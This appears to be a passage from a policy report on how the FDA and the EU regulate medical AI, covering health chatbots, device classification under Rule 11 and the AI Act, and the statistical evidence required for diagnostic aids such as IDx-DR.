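OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after the FDA revised the policy. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. It says the product can help users understand recent test results but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also says that more than 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. At launch, the product was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

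*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that the disclaimer should not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. People will predictably use the chatbot to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor, and on this view, failing to guard against that use is a design choice that shows intent.

That last step is the weakest, because almost any general product lacks barriers to some foreseeable use. The features OpenAI chose to build are better evidence. The company connected the model to patients' records and collected feedback from more than 260 physicians, partly on how urgently the model should encourage people to see a clinician. Judging urgency from symptoms and records comes close to triage. Users can also upload photos, and checking them for signs of disease would count as medical image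 analysis.

McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, suggested that professional use of ChatGPT Health could bring it to the FDA's attention. Under the statute's wording, patient use is more exposed to regulation than professional use, because the exclusion for decision support does not cover it. ChatGPT Health may have a good claim to wellness status when it suggests a workout, but a much weaker one when it interprets a blood test.

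Dexcom's product is narrower. In March 2024 the FDA cleared the company's Stelo, an over-the-counter glucose sensor for adults who do not take insulin. That December, Dexcom (2024) announced that Google's Gemini models would use data on glucose, activity and sleep to personalise Stelo's weekly reports, which offer tips on diet, exercise and sleep. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that Dexcom had evaluated the feature against FDA guidance and that it "did not require a premarket submission". This was Dexcom's conclusion, not an FDA decision.

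That conclusion is plausible if the text sticks to lifestyle tips. The sensor pierces the skin, so it could not qualify as a low-risk wellness product, but it already has clearance, and the FDA can consider the text function separately. Dexcom's plans would be harder to fit within the wellness policy. According to NBC Miami, the company wanted to move from weekly reports to real-time feedback and was exploring whether the technology could give early warning of potential problems. A warning that prompts medical action would go beyond the policy.

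### Do medical chatbots need approval?

Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden and four colleagues made the best-known case for regulation in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Their central claim, as given in DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), which shares the paper's title, is that language models become medical devices when they are used in medical decision-making. According to Healthcare in Europe's summary, they argue that the models have no built-in representation of medical truth and can give dangerous answers, while their conversational style may make users more confident in them. They conclude that almost every medical use needs regulatory control in both the EU and the United States. In the United States, they argue, the models' lack of explainability prevents them from qualifying as non-device software.

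The point about explainability now looks too broad, since a narrow tool for clinicians could show its sources well enough to meet criterion 4. It also matters little for chatbots that advise patients, because they cannot use that exclusion.

Gilbert and his colleagues were open to language models in medicine. TU Dresden (2023) reports that they described how developers could build models that regulators might approve, and explored new frameworks for doing so. Freyer and colleagues, including Gilbert, later looked for a middle ground between banning such products and letting them spread unchecked. They mention that regulators could choose not to enforce the rules for certain types of health application.

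Opponents of regulation reply that a general chatbot is more like a reference book or a search engine. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary took this view in a Fox Business interview about the January guidance. He said "we're not going to outrun that lion" about products that simply provide information (*FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). He said the agency would not shut down a product like ChatGPT or Google over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) adds that lighter oversight spares young companies large costs and lets competition decide which tools succeed.

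The comparison with a reference book works for some questions. Weissman contrasts "What is pneumonia?", which a chatbot can answer much as Wikipedia does, with how to treat a particular patient's pneumonia right now. A textbook can't adjust its answer to a patient's laboratory results. The Petrie-Flom Center similarly distinguishes chatbots from the health website WebMD, because a chatbot tailors its answer to the records a user uploads. The reference-book argument is therefore strong for a chatbot that only explains a disease, but weak for a product whose main attraction is that it uses the user's medical history.

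Makary's practical point is harder to answer. If the ability to give personal medical advice made software a device, the FDA would have to review every capable general model, despite these models having no definable medical use. The intended-use test avoids this, but it lets a company offer much the same capability with less oversight by describing it differently.

### What enforcement has followed

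The FDA has so far not regulated general chatbots. The Petrie-Flom Center described them as unregulated in May 2026, and MedTech Dive reported after the FDA's August discussion paper that commercial chatbots still fell outside the agency's purview. But FDA guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, so these accounts describe the agency's practice better than its legal position. The agency has challenged a consumer product's wellness claims before, in the WHOOP letter about a wearable, but it then changed the policy behind the challenge.

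Freyer and colleagues also blame app stores, which they argue have failed in their legal duty to keep unsafe medical apps from the public. State legislatures have been active, but the Petrie-Flom Center finds that their laws mostly address transparency, consumer protection and child safety. In December 2025 President Trump authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

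Pressure for action is strongest in mental health. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, by Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, cites documented harms, including suicides, and argues that regulators should treat models that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. More oversight of products with no medical purpose in their claims or design would probably require new legislation. The Department of Health and Human Services did not say directly whether the FDA is preparing a policy on generative AI in mental health, but the agency's list of guidance in preparation includes a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

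## How do the United States and the European Union classify machine-learning diagnostic aids?

Once a program counts as a medical device, its risk class largely determines who examines it before sale and how closely. Both the United States and the European Union base the class mainly on the program's stated purpose and the harm a wrong result could cause.

### The US classes and the routes to market

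The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, labelling the device properly and reporting serious incidents, but most Class I devices need no FDA review before sale. Class II covers devices for which general controls are not enough, so the FDA adds special controls. These are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular performance test or label warning. Class III covers devices whose risks neither set of controls can adequately manage, including many that sustain life. It also includes, by default, any new device that has no equivalent on the market.

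Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology only if that technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

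A company whose device has no predicate can request De Novo classification. The FDA then decides whether general controls, alone or with special controls, can manage the device's risks. If they can, the device goes into class I or II. If they cannot, it stays in class III and normally needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on its similarity to a predicate. The evidence required differs by route and type of device.

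A type of device can move between classes. The first commercial software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms reached the US market in 1998 through premarket approval (PMA). After two decades of experience with such software, the FDA moved it from class III to class II in January 2020, along with similar products for lung nodules and tooth decay.

### Triage, detection, characterisation and diagnosis

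The FDA has separate types for imaging software, and the main difference between them is what the software does for the clinician.

| Type | What the software does | How the type entered class II |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts a clinician to an urgent image, or moves the image up the queue, without marking it | De Novo for ContaCT, 2018 |
| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Moved down from class III, 2020 |
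| Characterisation | Assesses how suspicious a lesion is, once somebody has found it | De Novo for QuantX, 2017 |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds an abnormality and characterises it | De Novo for OsteoDetect, 2018 |

QuantX assesses breast lesions on MRI scans, and OsteoDetect looks for wrist fractures on X-rays. In all four types, a clinician makes the diagnosis. Class II also includes software that works with less supervision. In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient, without an eye specialist interpreting the image.

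Software built on the same pneumothorax model, with identical weights, could belong to different types depending on what it does with the model's output. If it only moves a suspicious film to the top of the radiologist's list, it is triage software. If it draws a box around the collapsed part of the lung, it is detection software, and if it also characterises the finding, it is detection and diagnosis software.

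Makers have a financial reason to choose the more modest claim. In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a slide presentation on the FDA's website, the radiologist Keith Dreyer estimates that testing software without clinicians costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months, while studies of clinicians using it, which he associates with diagnostic claims, cost millions and take years. By his count, only 13% of about 900 AI imaging devices in the United States were diagnostic products, and they covered 42 of 3,581 possible combinations of finding and imaging method.

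Dreyer considers this harmful. A triage product is not allowed to show the radiologist what it found, so the radiologist must still read the whole image, and Dreyer thinks such products make overwork worse. He adds that companies sell the same software as a diagnostic aid in other countries. This is good evidence that the US device type depends on what the maker claims the product does rather than on the technology. It is weaker evidence that the FDA is too strict, because a program that sorts a queue well may still mislead a radiologist who sees its markings, and the maker would need to run the more expensive study to find out.

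### How one decision creates a type

Viz.AI's ContaCT is an example of a device classified through the De Novo route. The software checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for signs of a blocked large artery, a cause of severe stroke, and sends an alert to a specialist's phone. No device of that kind was on the US market, so ContaCT would have been in class III by default. In February 2018 the FDA granted Viz.AI's De Novo request, placed the software in class II and wrote a regulation for a new device type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software".

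The regulation defines the type by function, without mentioning strokes or the brain. The software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. It does not direct their attention to a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. It runs alongside the usual process, which remains the default for every patient. The special controls include a detailed description of the algorithm, tests showing that it triages effectively, and labelling that explains its limitations.

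Later companies could skip the De Novo process and submit a 510(k), citing ContaCT or one of its successors as the predicate and showing that their software met the same special controls. In August 2018 the FDA cleared software from Aidoc that flags suspected bleeding in the brain, and in 2019 it cleared products that flag suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Within about two years, the device type had expanded from stroke scans to a different organ, disease and imaging method. The triage version of program A has had predicates since then.

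The system is efficient when a new product does a familiar job. It also makes the first decision important, because that decision sets the boundaries and controls for everything that follows.

### When the output is new

Program C, which drafts the findings from the X-ray, does not fit the triage type because its text describes what is in the image and often where it is. Its maker might try the detection and diagnosis type instead. That type covers software that gives the user information about the presence, location or characteristics of disease-specific findings. A sentence such as "small pneumothorax at the right apex" contains such information, and the definition does not require it to be a box or a score.

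The argument is harder to make for a full report. A wrist-fracture detector has one task, while a draft chest report covers the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes or wires, and may mention conditions that the maker never listed. The FDA could decide that this is a new intended use, which would rule out a 510(k) at the first step. It could also accept the intended use but find that the technology raises different questions of safety. For example, a draft report can refer to an earlier examination that never took place. Studies of wrist-fracture detectors do not address this error because those detectors cannot make it.

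If the FDA rejects the comparison, the maker can reduce the program's scope until it resembles an existing device, request De Novo classification, or seek a PMA. A successful De Novo request would create a device type for draft reports that later products could use as a predicate, as ContaCT's did for triage. But to write special controls, the FDA has to know the risks and which tests would reveal them, which is difficult when the output has no clear limits.

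Even a device that measures something harmless in a new way starts in class III, so starting there does not mean that the FDA has judged a product dangerous.

### Rule 11, step by step

The European Union sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. The manufacturer classifies a device by applying the rules in an annex to the Medical Device Regulation, without looking for a predecessor. Rule 11 is the one written for software.

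The main guide to EU classification is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of all the member states. Its guidance is not legally binding. The MDCG issued a revision on 17 June 2025. In *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, the consultant Sobande (2025) describes the revision as clarifying several points without substantive changes. The examples below come from a May 2025 draft of that revision.

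The manufacturer must first determine whether the software is a device. Software is not a device if it only stores, transmits or retrieves records, or if it provides general treatment pathways without reference to an individual patient. If the software is a device, the manufacturer classifies it under Rule 11, which has three parts.

1. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
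2. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
3. All other software is in class I.

If more than one rule or part of a rule applies, the software goes in the highest class that results. Software that controls hardware cannot be in a lower class than that hardware, but it can be in a higher one. In one of the MDCG's examples, a laser scanner for skin is in class IIa, but the software that controls it and analyses the images for melanoma is in class III.

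The MDCG considers the wording of the first part characteristic of all medical device software, including software that estimates the risk of a future disease, so little software falls into class I. The draft's examples of class I software are an app that predicts fertile days to help users conceive and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking.

Read literally, the exceptions could put most diagnostic software in class III, because almost any wrong diagnosis could conceivably lead to a death. The draft guidance limits them to cases where a decision based on incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to have such an impact. It also includes an indicative table, adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's risk framework, that combines the patient's condition with the importance of the information.

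| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the Forum's framework, software drives clinical management if it triages patients or aids a definitive diagnosis, and informs it if it offers options or background. In the MDCG's table, the top left cell includes software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment. The top right cell includes software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, because cancer is critical but the ranking only informs the doctor's choice.

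The two systems can classify the same stroke software differently. ContaCT's alert is class II in the United States. In Europe, the same analysis would be in class III, the highest, if the manufacturer presented it as a diagnosis on which to base treatment, and probably in class IIb if presented as triage.

### When a notified body must be involved

For class I software, the manufacturer generally assesses conformity and affixes the CE mark without outside review. For class IIa and above, a notified body must audit the manufacturer's quality management system and examine technical documentation. The examination is more extensive for higher classes. In class IIa it covers the documentation for a sample of the manufacturer's devices, and in class III it covers the documentation for every device.

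The boundary between classes I and IIa matters most because software in class IIa or above needs a notified body. Rule 11 puts so little software in class I that nearly all decision-support software that counts as a device in Europe needs one, including software for clinicians that would escape FDA review under the four US criteria. For example, a program that lists guideline-based treatments for kidney disease and shows its sources can be a non-device in the United States. In the European Union, the MDCG counts such decision-support software as a device because it gives recommendations for an individual patient, and the first part of Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa.

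### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, a general EU law that entered into force in August 2024, applies to medical devices in addition to device law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation, so an AI device that needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk.

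The term "high-risk" can be misleading, because a class IIa device is high-risk under the AI Act but is in the second-lowest class under device law. RAPS quotes the MDCG's explanation that the device class determines the AI Act status, not the reverse.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this resembles device law, which already requires risk management and technical documentation. The clearest additions are the requirements on data and logging. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the purpose of the requirements as addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complementing product law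 without duplicating it.

The notified body checks the AI Act's technical requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate AI assessment. The manufacturer can also build the Act's additional procedures into its existing quality system. Notified bodies designated under device law may check the AI requirements if the authorities have verified their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

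The amended act also gives some help to companies that build a device on another company's model. A supplier whose AI model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Separately, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A general-purpose chatbot company could use that exception to avoid helping medical developers, but it would then find it harder to attract them as customers.

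### The Digital Omnibus and its dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses Annex III lists as high-risk. They apply to products under Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

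Emergency triage software may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care and some of those are also medical devices. The European Union has specified that a system in both categories follows the device assessment procedure, but that provision does not specify which date applies. A cautious manufacturer would therefore prepare for December 2027.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the applicable date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before August 2028. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which could affect software sold to public hospitals if they count as public authorities for this purpose.

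The Omnibus may also reduce the requirements themselves. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law or another product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027. Until then, manufacturers will not know exactly which duties will apply to them, although they know when the duties start.

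### The proposed reform of device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would have removed medical devices from most of the AI Act by moving them from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, whereas for products in Section B those requirements apply only through the product's own legislation. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament backed the move on 26 March 2026. It quoted a specialist who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

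The final Omnibus did not include it. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices in Section A and move only machinery to Section B.

The question could return, because the Commission's plan for devices is in a separate bill. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would revise the Medical Device Regulation, and its full title still refers to amending the AI Act's Annex I list. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text, with some changes. It is unclear whether the committee kept the AI Act amendment after the May agreement. Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's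 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). As of early December, the reform is not law and the existing Rule 11 still applies.

The bill would also rewrite Rule 11. A Commission speaker quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software higher than necessary. Lawyers disagree about how much would change. A&O Shearman thinks the amendment could put significantly more software in class I, and Baker McKenzie (2025) says the main benefit for devices that move down is that they would no longer need notified-body assessment. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all device software will remain in at least class IIa.

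The disagreement also matters for the AI Act. A class I device normally needs no notified body, so it does not meet the second condition for high-risk status under Article 6(1). Moving a product from IIa to I would therefore remove the outside review and, unless Annex III also covered the product, the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Simple patient apps are most likely to benefit. Software that detects a collapsed lung is a poor candidate for reclassification, because the reform's stated aim is to match class to clinical risk.

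### Programs A, B and C under both systems

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 and assumes that each program uses machine learning.

| Program | United States | EU device class | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags a suspected pneumothorax | Class II, through a 510(k) | Probably IIb | Yes |
| B condenses the radiologist's findings | Not a device, if it meets criterion 4 | Uncertain; may not be a device | Only if it is a device in class IIa or above |
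| B adds the one diagnosis that a guideline supports | Legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce; class uncertain | IIa or above | Yes |
| C drafts the findings from the X-ray | Device; class uncertain | At least IIa, probably IIb or III | Yes |

Program A's European class depends on how its manufacturer describes it. A severe pneumothorax is a critical condition, and a flag used to decide which film the radiologist reads first drives clinical management, so the program falls in class IIb. If the manufacturer presented the flag as the diagnosis, the program would be closer to class III.

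The basic version of B is hard to classify in Europe. The MDCG does not count word processing software as a medical device, but it does count software that creates or modifies medical information for a medical purpose. A summary that only saves typing is closer to word processing, while one that the manufacturer advertises as helping the referring doctor choose a treatment is closer to a medical device. Dreyer is also unsure how the US treats summarisation. He puts a question mark beside it but counts drafting reports from images as a device use.

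The two systems differ most in practice on the version of B that adds a diagnosis. In the United States, it can be sold without a submission to the FDA. In the European Union, its manufacturer already needs a notified body, and must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements if the product launches after August 2028.

In the United States, program C would probably be in class II if a suitable predicate exists or the FDA creates a new device type. Otherwise it stays in class III. In the European Union, its class depends on how much a draft contributes to the diagnosis, which is unclear. A manufacturer could argue that the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the draft only assists, which would mean class IIb for a critical condition. A notified body could reply that a complete set of findings amounts to a diagnosis. Because C covers many conditions and the strictest result applies, the most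 dangerous condition within its intended purpose would determine its class.

### Generated text is not a criterion

These results do not depend on whether the software composes its output or selects it from a list. If the maker of program A replaced the flag with a sentence written by a language model, "Suspected pneumothorax, please review", and the sentence served the same purpose, the European class would stay the same. In the United States, the program could remain triage software if the maker showed that the new component raised no different safety questions. If the sentence said that the suspected pneumothorax was in the right lung, the program might no longer fit the triage type, because it would direct attention to a location, as an arrow on the image would.

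Rule 11 refers only to "information". The MDCG's draft defines output data as any data that software produces, including printed text, unformatted documents and free-text warnings. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which MDCG (2025) repeats in guidance on how the Act interacts with the medical device rules, also lists "content" as an output, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions. In the United States, the FDA's risk grid for generative devices is only a proposal, made in an August 2026 discussion paper.

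Generated output matters under two other provisions of the AI Act. One requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it, in a machine-readable form, as artificially generated. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026. Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt. The exemption might cover the basic version of B but would be difficult to argue for C.

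The second provision is a list of codes, added by the Omnibus, that define which kinds of AI system a notified body may assess under the AI Act. Machine-learning systems that process images have one code, and generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models, have another. A notified body designated only for the first code could assess program A but not program C, even if both devices were in class IIb.

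## What evidence must a diagnostic aid with fixed outputs show before clinical use?

The FDA or a notified body judges whether the maker's evidence supports its claim for Program A. There is no standard list of studies for the program's risk class, which is II in the United States and probably IIb in the European Union.

The maker of software with fixed outputs usually starts by defining the claim, setting aside test data, establishing the right answers and fixing a pass mark. It then measures how often the software is right, overall and in subgroups. If the risk or the claim requires it, the maker also studies clinicians using the software or runs a prospective trial.

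The most detailed US account of this process is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. The FDA placed it on the lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, then on 1 October 2026 made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, but they draw on the agency's experience of reviewing such devices, so makers have good reason to follow them.

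### The claim, the data and the right answers

The claim comes first because it determines what the maker has to test. If program A is for adults in emergency departments, its test images should come from those patients. Testing a claim that covers intensive care requires other images, because patients there often lie flat and have tubes and wires across the chest.

The test images must also be new to the model. A model can score well on its training images by learning to recognise something other than the disease. For example, many patients already treated for a pneumothorax have a chest drain, and a model may learn to recognise the drain. The FDA therefore wants the maker to keep test data away from the developers, and says the data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. It suggests three geographically diverse US sites may be enough. Makers that rely heavily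 on foreign data have to explain how those patients and their care compare with patients and care in the US.

For each test image, the maker needs a reference standard. When clinicians supply it, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they had and how often they disagreed. The clinicians should not see the software's output while deciding. The maker should also explain how it handled unclear cases, because dropping every image on which the clinicians disagreed would make the test easier than ordinary practice.

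The maker writes down the pass mark and the statistical method before running the test. The FDA warns against adjusting the model after seeing the results, since a maker that keeps adjusting and retesting can eventually pass by luck. The pass mark normally applies to the lower end of a confidence interval rather than to the measured figure, and this largely determines how big the study must be.

### How the pass mark sets the sample size

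Suppose program A finds 90 of 100 true cases. Its measured sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, but another hundred patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many studies each produced such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

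where *p* is the measured sensitivity, *n* is the number of true cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 0.8256 to 0.9448, or about 83% to 94%.

Program A passes if the lower end has to exceed 80% but fails if it has to exceed 85%, even though the program found 90% of the cases. The maker can narrow the interval only by testing more cases. Setting the lower end equal to the required bound *L* and solving for *n* gives *n* = *z*²*L*(1 − *L*)/(*p* − *L*)².

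| Required lower bound | True cases needed if the software finds 90% of them |
|---|---|
| 80% | 62 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 88% | 1,015 |

A careful maker would plan for more than this. Software whose true sensitivity is 90% will score below 90% in roughly half of all studies, so a study of 196 cases would be close to a coin toss. Statisticians usually choose a sample that gives a good chance of passing, such as 85%:

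*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.036√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the required bound and *p*₁ is the sensitivity the maker expects. For a bound of 85% and an expected sensitivity of 90%, the maker needs 409 true cases. If one X-ray in 20 shows a pneumothorax, finding that many would take about 8,200 consecutive films.

Few makers collect that many. They usually search an archive for positive cases instead, a practice called enrichment. This makes the study affordable, but it can inflate sensitivity if the added cases are more severe than usual. It also makes the share of flags that are correct higher than it would be in practice, because the condition is more common in the test set than in the clinic.

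### Testing the software alone

Standalone performance is the accuracy of the software by itself against the reference standard. It is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no output, but the maker can still influence it by choosing which images to count. Many programs reject poor-quality images. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs than the other. That app may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. The FDA recommends reporting how many images the software rejects and recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as wrong.

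A good average can also hide poor results in one group of patients. The FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other factors. Many of these subgroups are small, so their results can reveal a serious failure but often cannot rule out a moderate one. If 20 of program A's 100 true cases are in people under 40 and it finds 18, its sensitivity in that group is still 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The FDA expects a subgroup large enough for a firm conclusion only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

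### Testing the software with its users

A reader study compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the software on the same cases. According to the FDA, this kind of study is typically the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. In a common design, radiologists read the same archived images twice, once with the software and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases.

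Standalone performance cannot replace this comparison. Suppose radiologists working alone find 90 of 100 pneumothoraces, and a program also finds 90. If both find the same 90, the program adds no detections. If the program finds the 10 that the radiologists missed and 80 of those they found, radiologists using it could find all 100, provided they accepted every correct flag and kept every correct finding of their own. The program's sensitivity is 90% in both cases. Radiologists will also accept some false flags, and a reader study measures that too.

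A weakness of reader studies is that participants know they are being tested and that no patient depends on their answers. A prospective trial is closer to practice because researchers enrol patients as they arrive and follow a plan fixed in advance. The FDA does not ask for a prospective trial for every device. Such trials are most useful when the software will work without a specialist checking its output.

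### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, the retinal test that works without an eye specialist, is the best-known early example. It is now sold as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018, based partly on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

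The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then reported whether it had detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the images were not good enough.

Certified photographers next took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. IDx funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing the software or the results until the trial ended.

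To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers expected a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. They planned for 149 participants with the disease, the number the second formula above gives for a bound of 75%, an expected sensitivity of 85% and an 85% chance of passing.

| Measure | Bound to exceed | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
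| Sensitivity | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These results come from the 819 participants who had both a software result and an expert grading. The software identified 173 of the 198 with the disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Midway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and about half of the 198 came from that group. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those the raw counts give because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects specificity for this targeted recruitment. The researchers did not correct sensitivity in this way, though they found no sign that it varied with blood sugar.

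IDx-DR clearly passed, but the trial did not show that its true sensitivity was above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues present the result as exceeding 85%, which is true only of the measured figure, because the interval extends down to 81.8%. The FDA's 2025 draft says that comparing a measured figure with a target while ignoring the figure's uncertainty is generally not acceptable as the main analysis.

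Counting missing results as errors lowers the sensitivity modestly. The software rejected the images of 33 participants who had an expert grading, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would reduce the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading. When the researchers assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity was 80.7%, still above the required bound.

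The software's laboratory results were a poor guide to its performance in a clinic. An almost identical version had achieved a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, about ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice photographers and to a stricter reference standard, which covered more of the retina than the images available to the software. They also think that enrolling patients prospectively reduced selection bias.

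### A typical 510(k) detection aid

A typical detection aid marks possible abnormalities on images that a radiologist will read anyway, and a similar product (a predicate) is already on the market. Its maker can therefore usually test it on archived images and run a reader study, without enrolling new patients or affecting anyone's care. IDx-DR had no predicate, and its maker had to justify replacing the specialist's reading.

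The route to market does not fully determine the evidence. AEYE-DS, another retinal test that works without a specialist, received 510(k) clearance in November 2022. A copy of the device's record (Innolitics, 2022) gives a sensitivity of 93.0%, with an interval from 83.3% to 97.2%. Those figures match 53 detections among 57 true cases. The sensitivity is almost six points higher than that of IDx-DR, but the lower bound is only 1.5 points higher because the sample was so small. The company has since published *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), which reports three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in total.

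### Clinical evaluation in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device, whatever its class. For software, the MDCG's 2020 guidance divides the evidence into three parts.

1. Valid clinical association means that the output is connected to the condition it is supposed to reveal. For program A this is easy to show from textbooks, because doctors already diagnose pneumothorax from X-rays. For software that predicts heart disease from a photograph of the retina, it could be the hardest part.
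2. Technical performance means that the software accurately and reliably produces the intended output from its input. Program A should give a stable score for the same lung when the image comes from a different X-ray machine.
3. Clinical performance means that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients and users. Sensitivity and specificity in those patients usually belong here.

In the EU, the manufacturer must justify the amount of clinical evidence it provides, given the device's purpose and risks. Class III devices require new clinical investigations by default, with exceptions, but the maker of a class IIb program may be able to rely on existing data. It can also cite data from an equivalent device if it has sufficient access to those data, which a competitor has little reason to provide. A US company can use a competitor's product as a predicate without such access. The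 EU manufacturer must also keep updating the clinical evaluation after the product goes on sale.

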